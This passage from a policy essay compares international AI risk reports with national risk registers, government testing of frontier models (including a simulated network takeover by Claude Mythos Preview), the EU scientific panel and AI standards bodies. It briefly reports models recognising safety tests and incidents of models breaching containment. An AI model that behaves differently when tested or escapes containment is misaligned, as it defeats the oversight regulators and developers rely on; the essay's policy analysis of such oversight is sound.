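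Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources goes slightly further on its web page about the 2026 edition. The department summarises the edition's three scenarios for AI progress up to 2030 and concludes that the uncertainty "highlights a further need" for developers, researchers and policymakers to adopt appropriate risk management. The page is still an agenda-setting document, and it too would not exist without the Report.

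The department's conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from the uncertainty alone. Someone who thinks early rules usually fail could read the same three scenarios as a reason to wait. Defenders of neutrality want an accountable government to draw such conclusions, but it would be better if the department presented this one as its own judgement, because readers could easily mistake it for one of the scientists' findings.

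### Showing what a company should have known

Companies' lawyers may rely on the Report before regulators do. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, said the evidence in the 2026 edition was likely to become a reference point for several regulatory initiatives. It also recommended the edition to in-house lawyers and product teams as a guide to the risks. This prediction doesn't show that regulators have used the Report, and Covington advises on AI regulation, so it has some interest in making the subject sound important. But if companies' lawyers read the Report, officials could use it to show what a company should have known.

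Under the EU's code, a signatory must explain to the AI Office before release why a model's risks are acceptable, and describe the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that explanation would no longer hold. If a company submitted an explanation in April 2026 that relied on low scores in tests of dangerous capabilities, without mentioning that the model might have recognised the tests, an official could cite the 2026 edition as evidence that the problem was foreseeable.

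This is a way of interpreting an open legal term, but the Report would have to establish much less than in a dispute over the "state of the art". The official would only have to show that the problem was public knowledge by February 2026, not that the Report identifies the best available test or that scientists agree on how large the risk is. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI would find it especially hard to claim that they hadn't known, because all four have signed the code and Bengio and colleagues list them (Google as Google DeepMind) among the edition's reviewers.

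## Comparison with assessments made by single governments and the EU

The fourth premise is true only if an international report adds something regulators can't get elsewhere. Individual governments assess AI alongside other hazards in national risk registers and test particular models. The EU has a panel of experts with powers under the AI Act. These assessments are usually more useful than a summary of the literature for answering a question about one named model.

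### National risk registers

The UK's National Risk Register ranks the most serious hazards facing the country, from floods to terrorist attacks. It is the public version of an internal assessment, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The government published the latest edition in July 2026. In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), it counts 95 risks and explains how officials score them:

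- They describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst plausible version of an event once they have excluded highly unlikely extremes.
- They estimate the chance of it happening, within two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks and within five years for other risks.
- They convert this estimate into a likelihood score from one (below 0.2%) to five (above 25%).
- They score the impact from one to five, based on the most severe consequences across seven areas, such as human welfare and essential services.
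- Experts from industry, charities, universities and local bodies review the risks.

For example, the government gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a likelihood score of four, meaning a 5–25% chance, and the maximum score for impact. A minister can compare these scores with those for floods or power cuts. Neither international report lets a government compare AI with other risks in this way.

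But the register doesn't do so either, because it gives AI no score of its own. The government classes AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge like climate change, and assesses it by a different method in the *Chronic risks analysis* (2025). Officials must also show how chronic risks make sudden events worse. On cyberattacks, they write that AI can automate attacks and make them faster and easier to carry out. Defence Online (2026) reports that the seven risks added in July include cyber threats and interference in the democratic process.

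The National Risk Register's scores are too coarse to show much of AI's effect. If AI raised the chance of a major cyberattack within two years from 6% to 20%, the likelihood score would stay at four. The minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the science ministry keeps a more specific AI risk register, which includes scenarios for loss of control. A regulator could cite the National Risk Register to justify a law on AI-assisted hacking, but not to show how much of the danger comes from AI, let alone from one company's model.

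### The UK's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the UK AI Security Institute published the results of its own tests of the model that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control, which the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours.

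Evaluators gave the model access to the network, told it to attack, and allowed it up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

With only ten attempts, the true success rate could, by a rough calculation, be anywhere from 7% to 65%. The network was also easier to attack than many real ones, since it had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have triggered security alerts. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had gained access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

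Other details suggest that the test understated the danger. The model was still making progress near its token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further. The model failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial control systems. However, it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the result is little evidence of how well it can attack industrial equipment.

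In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer version of Mythos Preview. It took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The improvement on The Last Ones could be due to chance, but the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. A regulator who cites the April result therefore has to specify which version the institute tested.

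A synthesis can include evidence like this only after someone has run the test. The Report's February edition came out before the model did, and the UN panel's July account relied on Anthropic and Mozilla, which both had closer ties to the model than the institute has. The test also simulated a whole attack, unlike most of the evaluations that Bengio and colleagues describe.

The institute also provides a partial check on METR's task-length figures. In February it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's data on software tasks. The two measures give similar results on different tasks, but they have similar limits. Mythos Preview completed all six of the institute's longest tasks on every attempt, so harder tasks are needed to measure newer models.

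### Testing and access restrictions in the United States

The American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to give it early access. These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI has no permanent legal standing.

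In June, administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, according to unnamed sources cited in the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The order set up a voluntary process for vetting advanced models for up to 30 days before release. CAISI continued to test models internally.

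The government restricted access to new models before that process was ready. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* that Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline after the government barred foreign nationals from using them. Two weeks later, on 26 June, the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI said that only customers approved by the administration could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol, and added that this should not become the long-term default.

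It is unclear how voluntary these arrangements were. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a republished CNBC report, quotes a White House official who denied that the government approves private companies' releases, but two unnamed people told CNBC that the administration was deciding who got access. Both accounts could be technically true, since a company that has just seen a competitor's models blocked has a strong reason to agree to a government request.

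The United States acted much faster than any international body could have, but it published little that would let outsiders judge whether the restrictions were justified. Brad Carson, who heads a political group that supports AI safety, accepted that governments may recall dangerous models but called the US approach "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless" (Gold, 2026, *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*). In August, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the new review process were still confidential.

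### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. Unlike the international bodies, it has a formal way to ask for action on a particular model.

#### How the Commission chose the members

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows a scientific panel of up to 60 experts, who serve renewable two-year terms. Experts apply through an open call, and the European Commission selects them for their expertise and independence. They can't have a job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence, and the Commission must publish their declarations of interest. Critics have asked for similar disclosure on the UN panel.

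Governments don't nominate the panel's members, but the panel has nationality quotas. If suitable candidates apply, each EU country gets at least one member and at most three, as do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. In *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, Zenner (2025), an adviser in the European Parliament, blames EU governments for imposing these quotas. Zenner doubts that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus can each supply a suitable expert on advanced AI, and wants the Commission to recruit more people with experience of testing models.

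The Commission appointed all 60 members of the EU panel on 1 June 2026. Every EU country has at least one member, and 11 members come from countries other than EU states, Iceland and Norway. The Commission's list includes several specialists in advanced AI, such as Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, so the quotas did not exclude them. Bengio is also a member, so the panel's agreement with the Report or the UN panel would not be fully independent either.

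#### What a qualified alert does

The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a general-purpose model by issuing a qualified alert. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, it may do so if it has reason to suspect that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The law presumes that a model meets those conditions if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

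In a hypothetical case, some members read the UK's test results and worry that criminals will use Mythos Preview against European hospitals:

1. At least 31 of the 60 members have to vote for an alert. It must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the company.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to decide what to do. If it asks for more information, the two weeks don't start until it receives the answer.
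3. The AI Office either closes the alert or informs the AI Board, where EU governments are represented, and takes action.
4. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model or request measures from the company. It may also classify the model as having systemic risk, which brings stricter duties, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains.

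The test results would help with the first step but might not be enough. They show that the model can take over a weakly defended network, but the panel's members would also need reason to suspect a concrete risk in the EU. Anthropic had given only selected partners access to the model, so the panel would have to consider whether criminals could obtain it. The Report's finding that many models recognise tests would be even less suitable, because it doesn't identify a particular model.

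A member of the EU's scientific panel can ask the Commission to demand information from a company if a third of the panel's members support the request. The AI Office may refuse a request that isn't necessary or proportionate. Only the few members working on that task can see the information the Commission obtains.

The European Commission's *Recital 163* says alerts trigger follow-ups "such as investigations", but the operative rules let the AI Office close an alert without acting. The panel can therefore force the AI Office to consider a risk, but it can't order an investigation or restrict a model.

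By late November 2026, the Commission had not announced any qualified alert. There may have been a confidential one, since the rules on publication don't specifically mention alerts. The panel has still contributed to enforcement. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, panel members suggested questions for formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. The AI Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

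### How these assessments compare with the international reports

| | UK risk register | UK and US testing | EU panel | The Report and the UN panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Not part of the scoring method | Early access by agreement | Company information through the Commission | No right of access |
| Speed | Updated at intervals | Weeks for the Mythos test | Two weeks to process a complete alert | About a year, with shorter updates or briefs |
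| Secrecy | Leaves out highly sensitive risks | UK publishes summaries; US told CAISI to stop publishing | Publishes opinions, except confidential material | Publish their findings and sources |
| Independence | Government departments score risks | Government staff | Outside experts chosen by the Commission | Outside experts, with differing government roles |
| Legal effect | None on AI companies | None from a test alone | Can prompt enforcement | None |
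| Acceptance abroad | Designed for one country | Depends on trust in that government | Formal role only within the EU's legal system | Broadest, but without US backing |

The entry on speed makes the EU's procedure look faster than it has been so far. Legal powers did not make the EU panel quicker than the UN panel after the July break-in at Hugging Face. The UN panel published its brief on 21 September, and the EU panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on 9 October. The EU panel was only a few months old, however, and its work may prove more consequential because its questions went to the companies.

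The comparison supports only part of the fourth premise. An official who wants to know whether a particular model can carry out a cyberattack should use a government test, and would learn little more from the Report. The international reports are more useful for interpreting such results together, because they can compare tests from several countries with academic research. They can also cover subjects that a testing institute may not study, such as employment or the effect of chatbots on learning.

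State-nominated assessments are also more valuable than national ones to countries that can't test advanced models. A regulator in Kenya could rely directly on the British institute's results, but would have had no part in deciding what the institute tested or published. Kenya had a nominee on the Report's advisory panel and could comment on the draft. This gives the regulator a somewhat better answer to a company that asks why Kenya should accept a foreign assessment.

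### Whether governments favour their own companies

A government that profits from its AI industry has a reason to play down the risks of that industry's products. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, described the institute as part of a government strategy that treated AI as a "huge economic opportunity" and warned that premature regulation could damage innovation. The same institute provided the Report's secretariat, so using the Report instead of a British test doesn't entirely remove this conflict of interest.

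Political pressure on CAISI is easier to document. The White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Tom's Hardware relays a report that officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. This does not show that anyone changed a test result. But a government can also mislead by publishing only the tests that suit it, and outsiders cannot check for this if CAISI publishes nothing.

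In June, the American government restricted its own country's leading models, which is hard to explain as favouritism towards their developers. A country with few leading developers might instead exaggerate the danger of foreign products. American companies could suspect this of the EU, whose panel is mostly European. The suspicion would be easier to answer if an institute in another country repeated the test. The British institute has made this easier by releasing Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use.

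An international report has some protection against political pressure because no single government controls the text. A British official who wanted the Report to minimise a risk would have to persuade the Chair and writers from several countries. However, the writers can't correct for test results that a government never released.

### Compiling national assessments

One proposal would combine governments' local knowledge with an international body's broader view. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University describes it in the Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*. National bodies would collect data and assess AI risks under common guidance. The UN panel would then compile their reports, and the UN could ask for missing information.

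Other international agencies already work this way. The World Health Organization monitors epidemic risks through national reports, the International Civil Aviation Organization has a risk-assessment tool for national regulators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency uses countries' self-assessments of nuclear risk. The approach is cheaper for the UN than assessing every country itself, and governments may take more responsibility for findings they produced. The panel could also compare countries over time and look for signs that a particular policy had worked, which would help fill the gap in evidence on which rules reduce harm.

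Fournier-Tombs recognises that national reports could be late, incomplete or uneven in quality, and that differences in method would make them hard to combine. For example, the British register gives a likelihood score of four to a cyberattack with a 15% chance of occurring within two years. Another country that faced the same risk and used the same scale, but looked five years ahead, would estimate the chance at about 33%, assuming a constant yearly risk, and give it a five. Someone who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the second country was in more danger.

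Comparing test results could be just as misleading. The British institute uses up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks but only 2.5 million in the tasks it uses to estimate doubling times. If two countries tested similar models with different token limits, the test with the higher limit would probably make its model look more dangerous. The panel would need common rules on token limits, model versions and the number of attempts before it could compare the results.

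Secrecy is a harder problem because no government has to send AI test results to the UN panel, whereas some existing systems have agreements that require countries to report. The United States voted against appointing the panel and has stopped its own testing body from publishing, so it is unlikely to volunteer its most sensitive findings. Without them, a global compilation would lack much of the evidence on the most capable models.

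It would be more realistic to start with data that governments are less likely to treat as secret, such as how widely people use AI, which harms they report and which rules are in force. Even countries with little AI adoption would have incidents to report, because criminals can use AI to attack a hospital that has never bought an AI product. Fournier-Tombs suggests that such countries face little AI risk, but this is true only of some harms.

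## Comparison with standards bodies

A government laboratory can test one model, but companies will only test their models in the same way if they share a written procedure, which is what standards bodies produce. The fourth premise therefore also requires an international assessment to add something that standards don't supply. The assessment currently does this, mainly because the EU's AI standards cover different products from the ones the Report mainly focuses on.

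### Who writes and votes on a standard

The main international committee for AI standards is SC 42. It belongs to JTC 1, the joint technical committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Each country takes part through one national standards body, such as ANSI in the United States or BSI in the UK. A national body usually proposes a project, the committee's participating members vote on whether to start it, and experts nominated by the members write a draft.

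Committee members can then comment on successive drafts until they agree on the technical content, although Standards Norway (2024) notes that they may skip this stage. Next, all ISO members have 12 weeks to vote. According to ISO, a draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A draft can therefore pass with ten of 40 votes against it. A final yes-or-no vote lasts two months.

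The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. A working group writes each draft, and its convenor judges whether the group has reached consensus, according to ITS Standards' *How we work*. National members then vote and comment at the enquiry stage. After revisions, they normally take a weighted Formal Vote.

CEN-CENELEC (2023) changed the rules that July so that votes from members in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) are decisive for standards the European Commission has requested. If these members vote no and the full membership votes yes, the committee looks for a compromise. If that fails, the area's members decide under CEN's *Voting policy*. BSI can therefore vote on a standard for the EU AI Act, but it and other members from outside the area can't get the standard adopted if the area's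 members oppose it. The British government has far more influence over the Report.

CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote* defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". The people in charge must also try to reconcile conflicting arguments. The document defines unanimity separately, as the absence of negative votes, so a standard can have consensus even if some countries vote against it. Consensus is a weaker requirement than the IPCC's line-by-line approval, but it gives regulators a text that national bodies have voted on, which neither international AI report does.

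### Management standards, test methods and the NIST framework

ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard published in 2023, covers how an organisation sets its AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own work. An auditor can certify that a company does these things, but the certificate does not show that any particular model is safe.

A test method specifies how to measure a property of a product. ISO/IEC TS 4213, for instance, covers measuring the performance of systems that sort inputs into categories. If a hospital buys software that looks for tumours in scans, a laboratory using a test method would measure how often the software makes mistakes, while an auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 would check who reviews those mistakes and what happens afterwards.

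The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2023, is looser than either. It groups a company's tasks under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage), and companies choose which parts to use. This makes it easy to adopt but hard to audit, because two companies can both claim to follow it while doing quite different things.

Frameworks and management standards suit an immature field, because people can agree that a company should assess a risk even when they have not yet agreed how to measure it. But a company can follow a good process fully and still rely on a poor test.

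Management standards can also be designed for a different purpose than a particular law. The European Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 to meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system but rejected it, partly because of "foundational differences" over the concept of risk. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which can include losing a customer, whereas the AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 may have done much of the necessary work, but EU law gives it no presumption of compliance.

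### From the Commission's request to legal effect

EU product laws usually contain only general requirements and leave the technical details to harmonised standards. For the AI Act, a standard goes through six steps:

1. The Commission requests it. It sent CEN and CENELEC a first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act's publication, and an amended one in 2025.
2. JTC 21 drafts it. Seven Commission officials are registered as observers, who advise on the law but don't vote or write the text. CEN and CENELEC report on progress every six months.
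3. National members comment and vote.
4. The Commission checks the result against the Act and the request. Its checklist covers matters such as whether the tests are reproducible and the wording leaves "no room for arbitrary choices".
5. If satisfied, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal of the European Union.
6. Authorities must then presume that a system that conforms to the standard meets the legal requirements that the standard covers.

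Once the reference to a harmonised standard is published in the Official Journal of the EU, companies that follow the standard are presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. This is called the presumption of conformity. Companies can ignore the standard, but they must then show compliance in some other way. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after publication, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the reference.

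EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to complete these steps for the AI Act. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as applying to organisations that provide AI systems in any sector. Following it helps a company meet the duty to have a quality management system, but creates no presumption that its product is accurate or that people can oversee it properly.

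The amended request covers only high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. The Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models are in other articles, and companies can use the EU's code of practice to meet them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the computing threshold for those models as a matter for the Act itself, not for a standard. So even if JTC 21 finishes everything the Commission has requested, officials will not have a harmonised standard for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. This is the best evidence for the fourth premise, because the Report examines that kind of risk. The evidence would be weaker if the Commission requested standards for general-purpose models.

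### Late standards and postponed duties

A Luxembourg government fact sheet on Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. Many of the published documents do not set requirements for AI products; one, for example, covers the competence of professional AI ethicists. The table shows the stage reached by four documents that matter for the Act.

| Document | Subject | Latest recorded step |
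|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Legal effect, October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Enquiry, May 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Enquiry, May 2026 |

The risk management date comes from the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the cybersecurity draft reached its enquiry about eight months late, and publication is forecast for January 2027. The logging draft was more than 15 months late, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives a forecast date of 30 May 2027.

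The delay has several likely causes. JTC 21 began work before the Act was final, and it couldn't simply adopt the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, because the Commission had rejected it. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail, the structure and scope of the standards, and how they fitted together. The size of the project probably added to the delay, since more than 1,000 experts have contributed, according to *AI Agents Under EU Law*.

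In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up standards development by skipping the Formal Vote on a standard if its enquiry had a positive result, and dealing with the comments in the next version. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. A consumer group that finds a flaw during an enquiry may therefore have to wait for the next version to see it fixed.

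Legislators then moved the deadlines. The Commission had proposed a delay so that "standards, specifications and guidelines" would be ready first, as its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen put it in TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The resulting law, the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page notes, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the new dates:

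- 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, instead of August 2026
- 2 August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, instead of August 2027

EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties partly because standards were late. The law's second recital also cites delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment (European Union, 2026), and TRT World mentions lobbying by technology companies and pressure from Washington. Still, the postponement shows how much EU legislators depend on standards. Companies don't have to use them, yet legislators weren't willing to enforce the duties without them. By contrast, no legislature has postponed a duty because an edition of the Report was late.

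The new deadline may still be tight. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) reports that EN 18286 was at the enquiry stage in October 2025. It took about another year to gain legal effect. At the same pace, the risk management standard would be ready around May 2027, seven months before the first high-risk duties apply. If the logging standard comes out on 30 May 2027 and the Commission takes three months to approve it, as it did with EN 18286, companies will have about three months to adapt.

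### Criticism of standards bodies and their replies

#### Who takes part

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU institutions. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned summary of the group's research, reports that 55% of 143 JTC 21 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society.

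In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission cited a different result from a JTC 21 survey, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both figures could be accurate, since the 143 people are a small share of those involved and some of the survey's independents might count as consultants in the other tally. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the survey results are behind a login and the membership list on the same platform doesn't give employers.

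The Commission also defended companies' active participation as reasonable, because they have the technical knowledge and are the main users of the standards. It rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, which require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, because AI providers would then have to leave. This is a good argument against excluding companies, but a much weaker one against the complainant's other request, that experts' affiliations be public, since a company can disclose who employs its expert and keep its seat.

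#### What outsiders can see

When Corporate Europe Observatory first complained about missing minutes and participant lists, the Commission pointed out that transparency is part of the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct (European Commission, *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). Under the same code, participants who use information from outside the official minutes agree not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. Some confidentiality probably helps experts change their minds during negotiations, but it also makes it hard to tell who argued for a lenient requirement.

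CEN and CENELEC reply that anyone can comment on a draft during the enquiry, and that they have made unusual efforts to publicise the AI work through a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The enquiry is a safeguard, and it makes the process more open than the Report's, where only invited reviewers comment, but the working group has already made most of the choices by then.

Access to finished standards is also disputed, because CEN and CENELEC earn money by selling them, whereas both international AI reports are free to read. In March 2024, the EU's highest court found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards that two non-profit organisations had asked to see (Euronews, 2024). The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that are part of EU law, but argues that the ruling does not cover drafts because they have no legal effect.

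The European Ombudsman was evidently not fully satisfied, and on 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make AI standard-setting more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

#### What it costs to take part

A large company can pay someone to attend standards meetings for several years, but most charities can't. The EU therefore funds four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The consumer body ANEC receives about €1.37 million a year on average and the trade union confederation ETUC €366,000. These amounts cover all their standards work, not only AI.

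The money has had some effect. ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group and says in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning. The small-business organisation leads the working group on quality and risk management. But the environmental organisation mostly just follows the work, and the Commission acknowledges that the length and cost of the process remain obstacles. The funding also doesn't help people outside Europe. Poorer countries can join SC 42 through their national standards bodies, but they need experts to send.

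#### Value choices in technical language

A more basic criticism is that some questions depend on values rather than technical knowledge. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and someone has to decide what is appropriate. Suppose that ten of 1,000 patients have a disease. Software that declares everyone healthy is right 99% of the time but misses every sick patient. A committee that measured overall accuracy would approve this software, though no doctor would want it. A measure based on missed cases could lead to many healthy people having unnecessary biopsies. To choose a measure, the committee has to decide how many unnecessary biopsies are worth one earlier diagnosis.

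*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) observes that European standards committees typically avoid hard normative questions. This restraint is the best reply to the charge that engineers are making political decisions, but it leaves those decisions to each company. The problem is worse for standards that apply to every sector. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), the Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a few general requirements, with sector-specific ones only when strictly necessary. The paper itself proposes making robustness standards more sensitive to context. A general standard can require a company to choose and justify an error rate, but it can't sensibly set the same rate for cancer screening and for sorting job applications.

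A scientific assessment doesn't solve this problem either, but it could make the value choices easier to notice by explaining which patients or applicants each measure favours. Legislators could then set the limit themselves and ask the committee only for a way to measure it.

### When a measurement is ready for a standard

Standardising a test too early can do lasting harm, because companies will build their procedures around it and auditors will keep using it after researchers have found something better. Leaving it too late means that each company picks the test that suits its product. An assessment could help a committee to decide, by collecting evidence on a few questions:

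- Do independent laboratories get similar results from the same model?
- Does the score predict what happens in real use?
- Can a developer, or the model itself, distort the score?
- Will the test still distinguish between models in two years?

METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time. If a standards committee had required stricter controls for any model with a time horizon above 180 minutes, GPT-5 would have been exempt in December 2025 and covered in January 2026, because METR estimated its horizon at 138 minutes on the original tasks and 214 on the revised ones. The uncertainty ranges for both estimates include 180 minutes. A committee that knew this would probably conclude that the measure is useful for tracking progress but not ready to serve as a legal threshold.

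The committee could still standardise how laboratories report such tests. A short standard could require laboratories to state the test conditions, such as the token limit, and whether the model appeared to recognise the test. Experts can agree that laboratories should disclose these details even if they disagree about how dangerous a high score is. The accumulated results would help a later committee choose a better test.

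*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* explains that Article 15(2) of the AI Act supports the development of benchmarks and measurement methods for accuracy separately from harmonised standards. Researchers could use this process to try out a method before a standards committee gives it legal weight.

An assessment is a useful second opinion on a proposed test because many members of a standards committee work for companies whose products the test will measure. But some of those companies also review the Report, and the Report summarises tests without checking whether a procedure is precise enough for two laboratories to follow. The committee would have to commission trials to check that.

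Standards list the documents that users must apply separately from the background reading in the bibliography. If a committee cited the Report in a standard, the citation would belong in the bibliography, because the Report contains no procedure for a company to follow. A citation there can explain why the committee chose a test, but it can't create a duty.

Assessments could also help committees notice when a standard is out of date. On CyberGym, the test based on known software flaws, the best models' success rate rose almost fourfold in about a year. A standard built around that set of flaws would soon have stopped distinguishing strong models from very strong ones. Committees would do better to standardise the procedure, keep the list of tasks in a separate document they can change quickly, and review the list whenever a new assessment shows that the leading models have nearly solved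 it.
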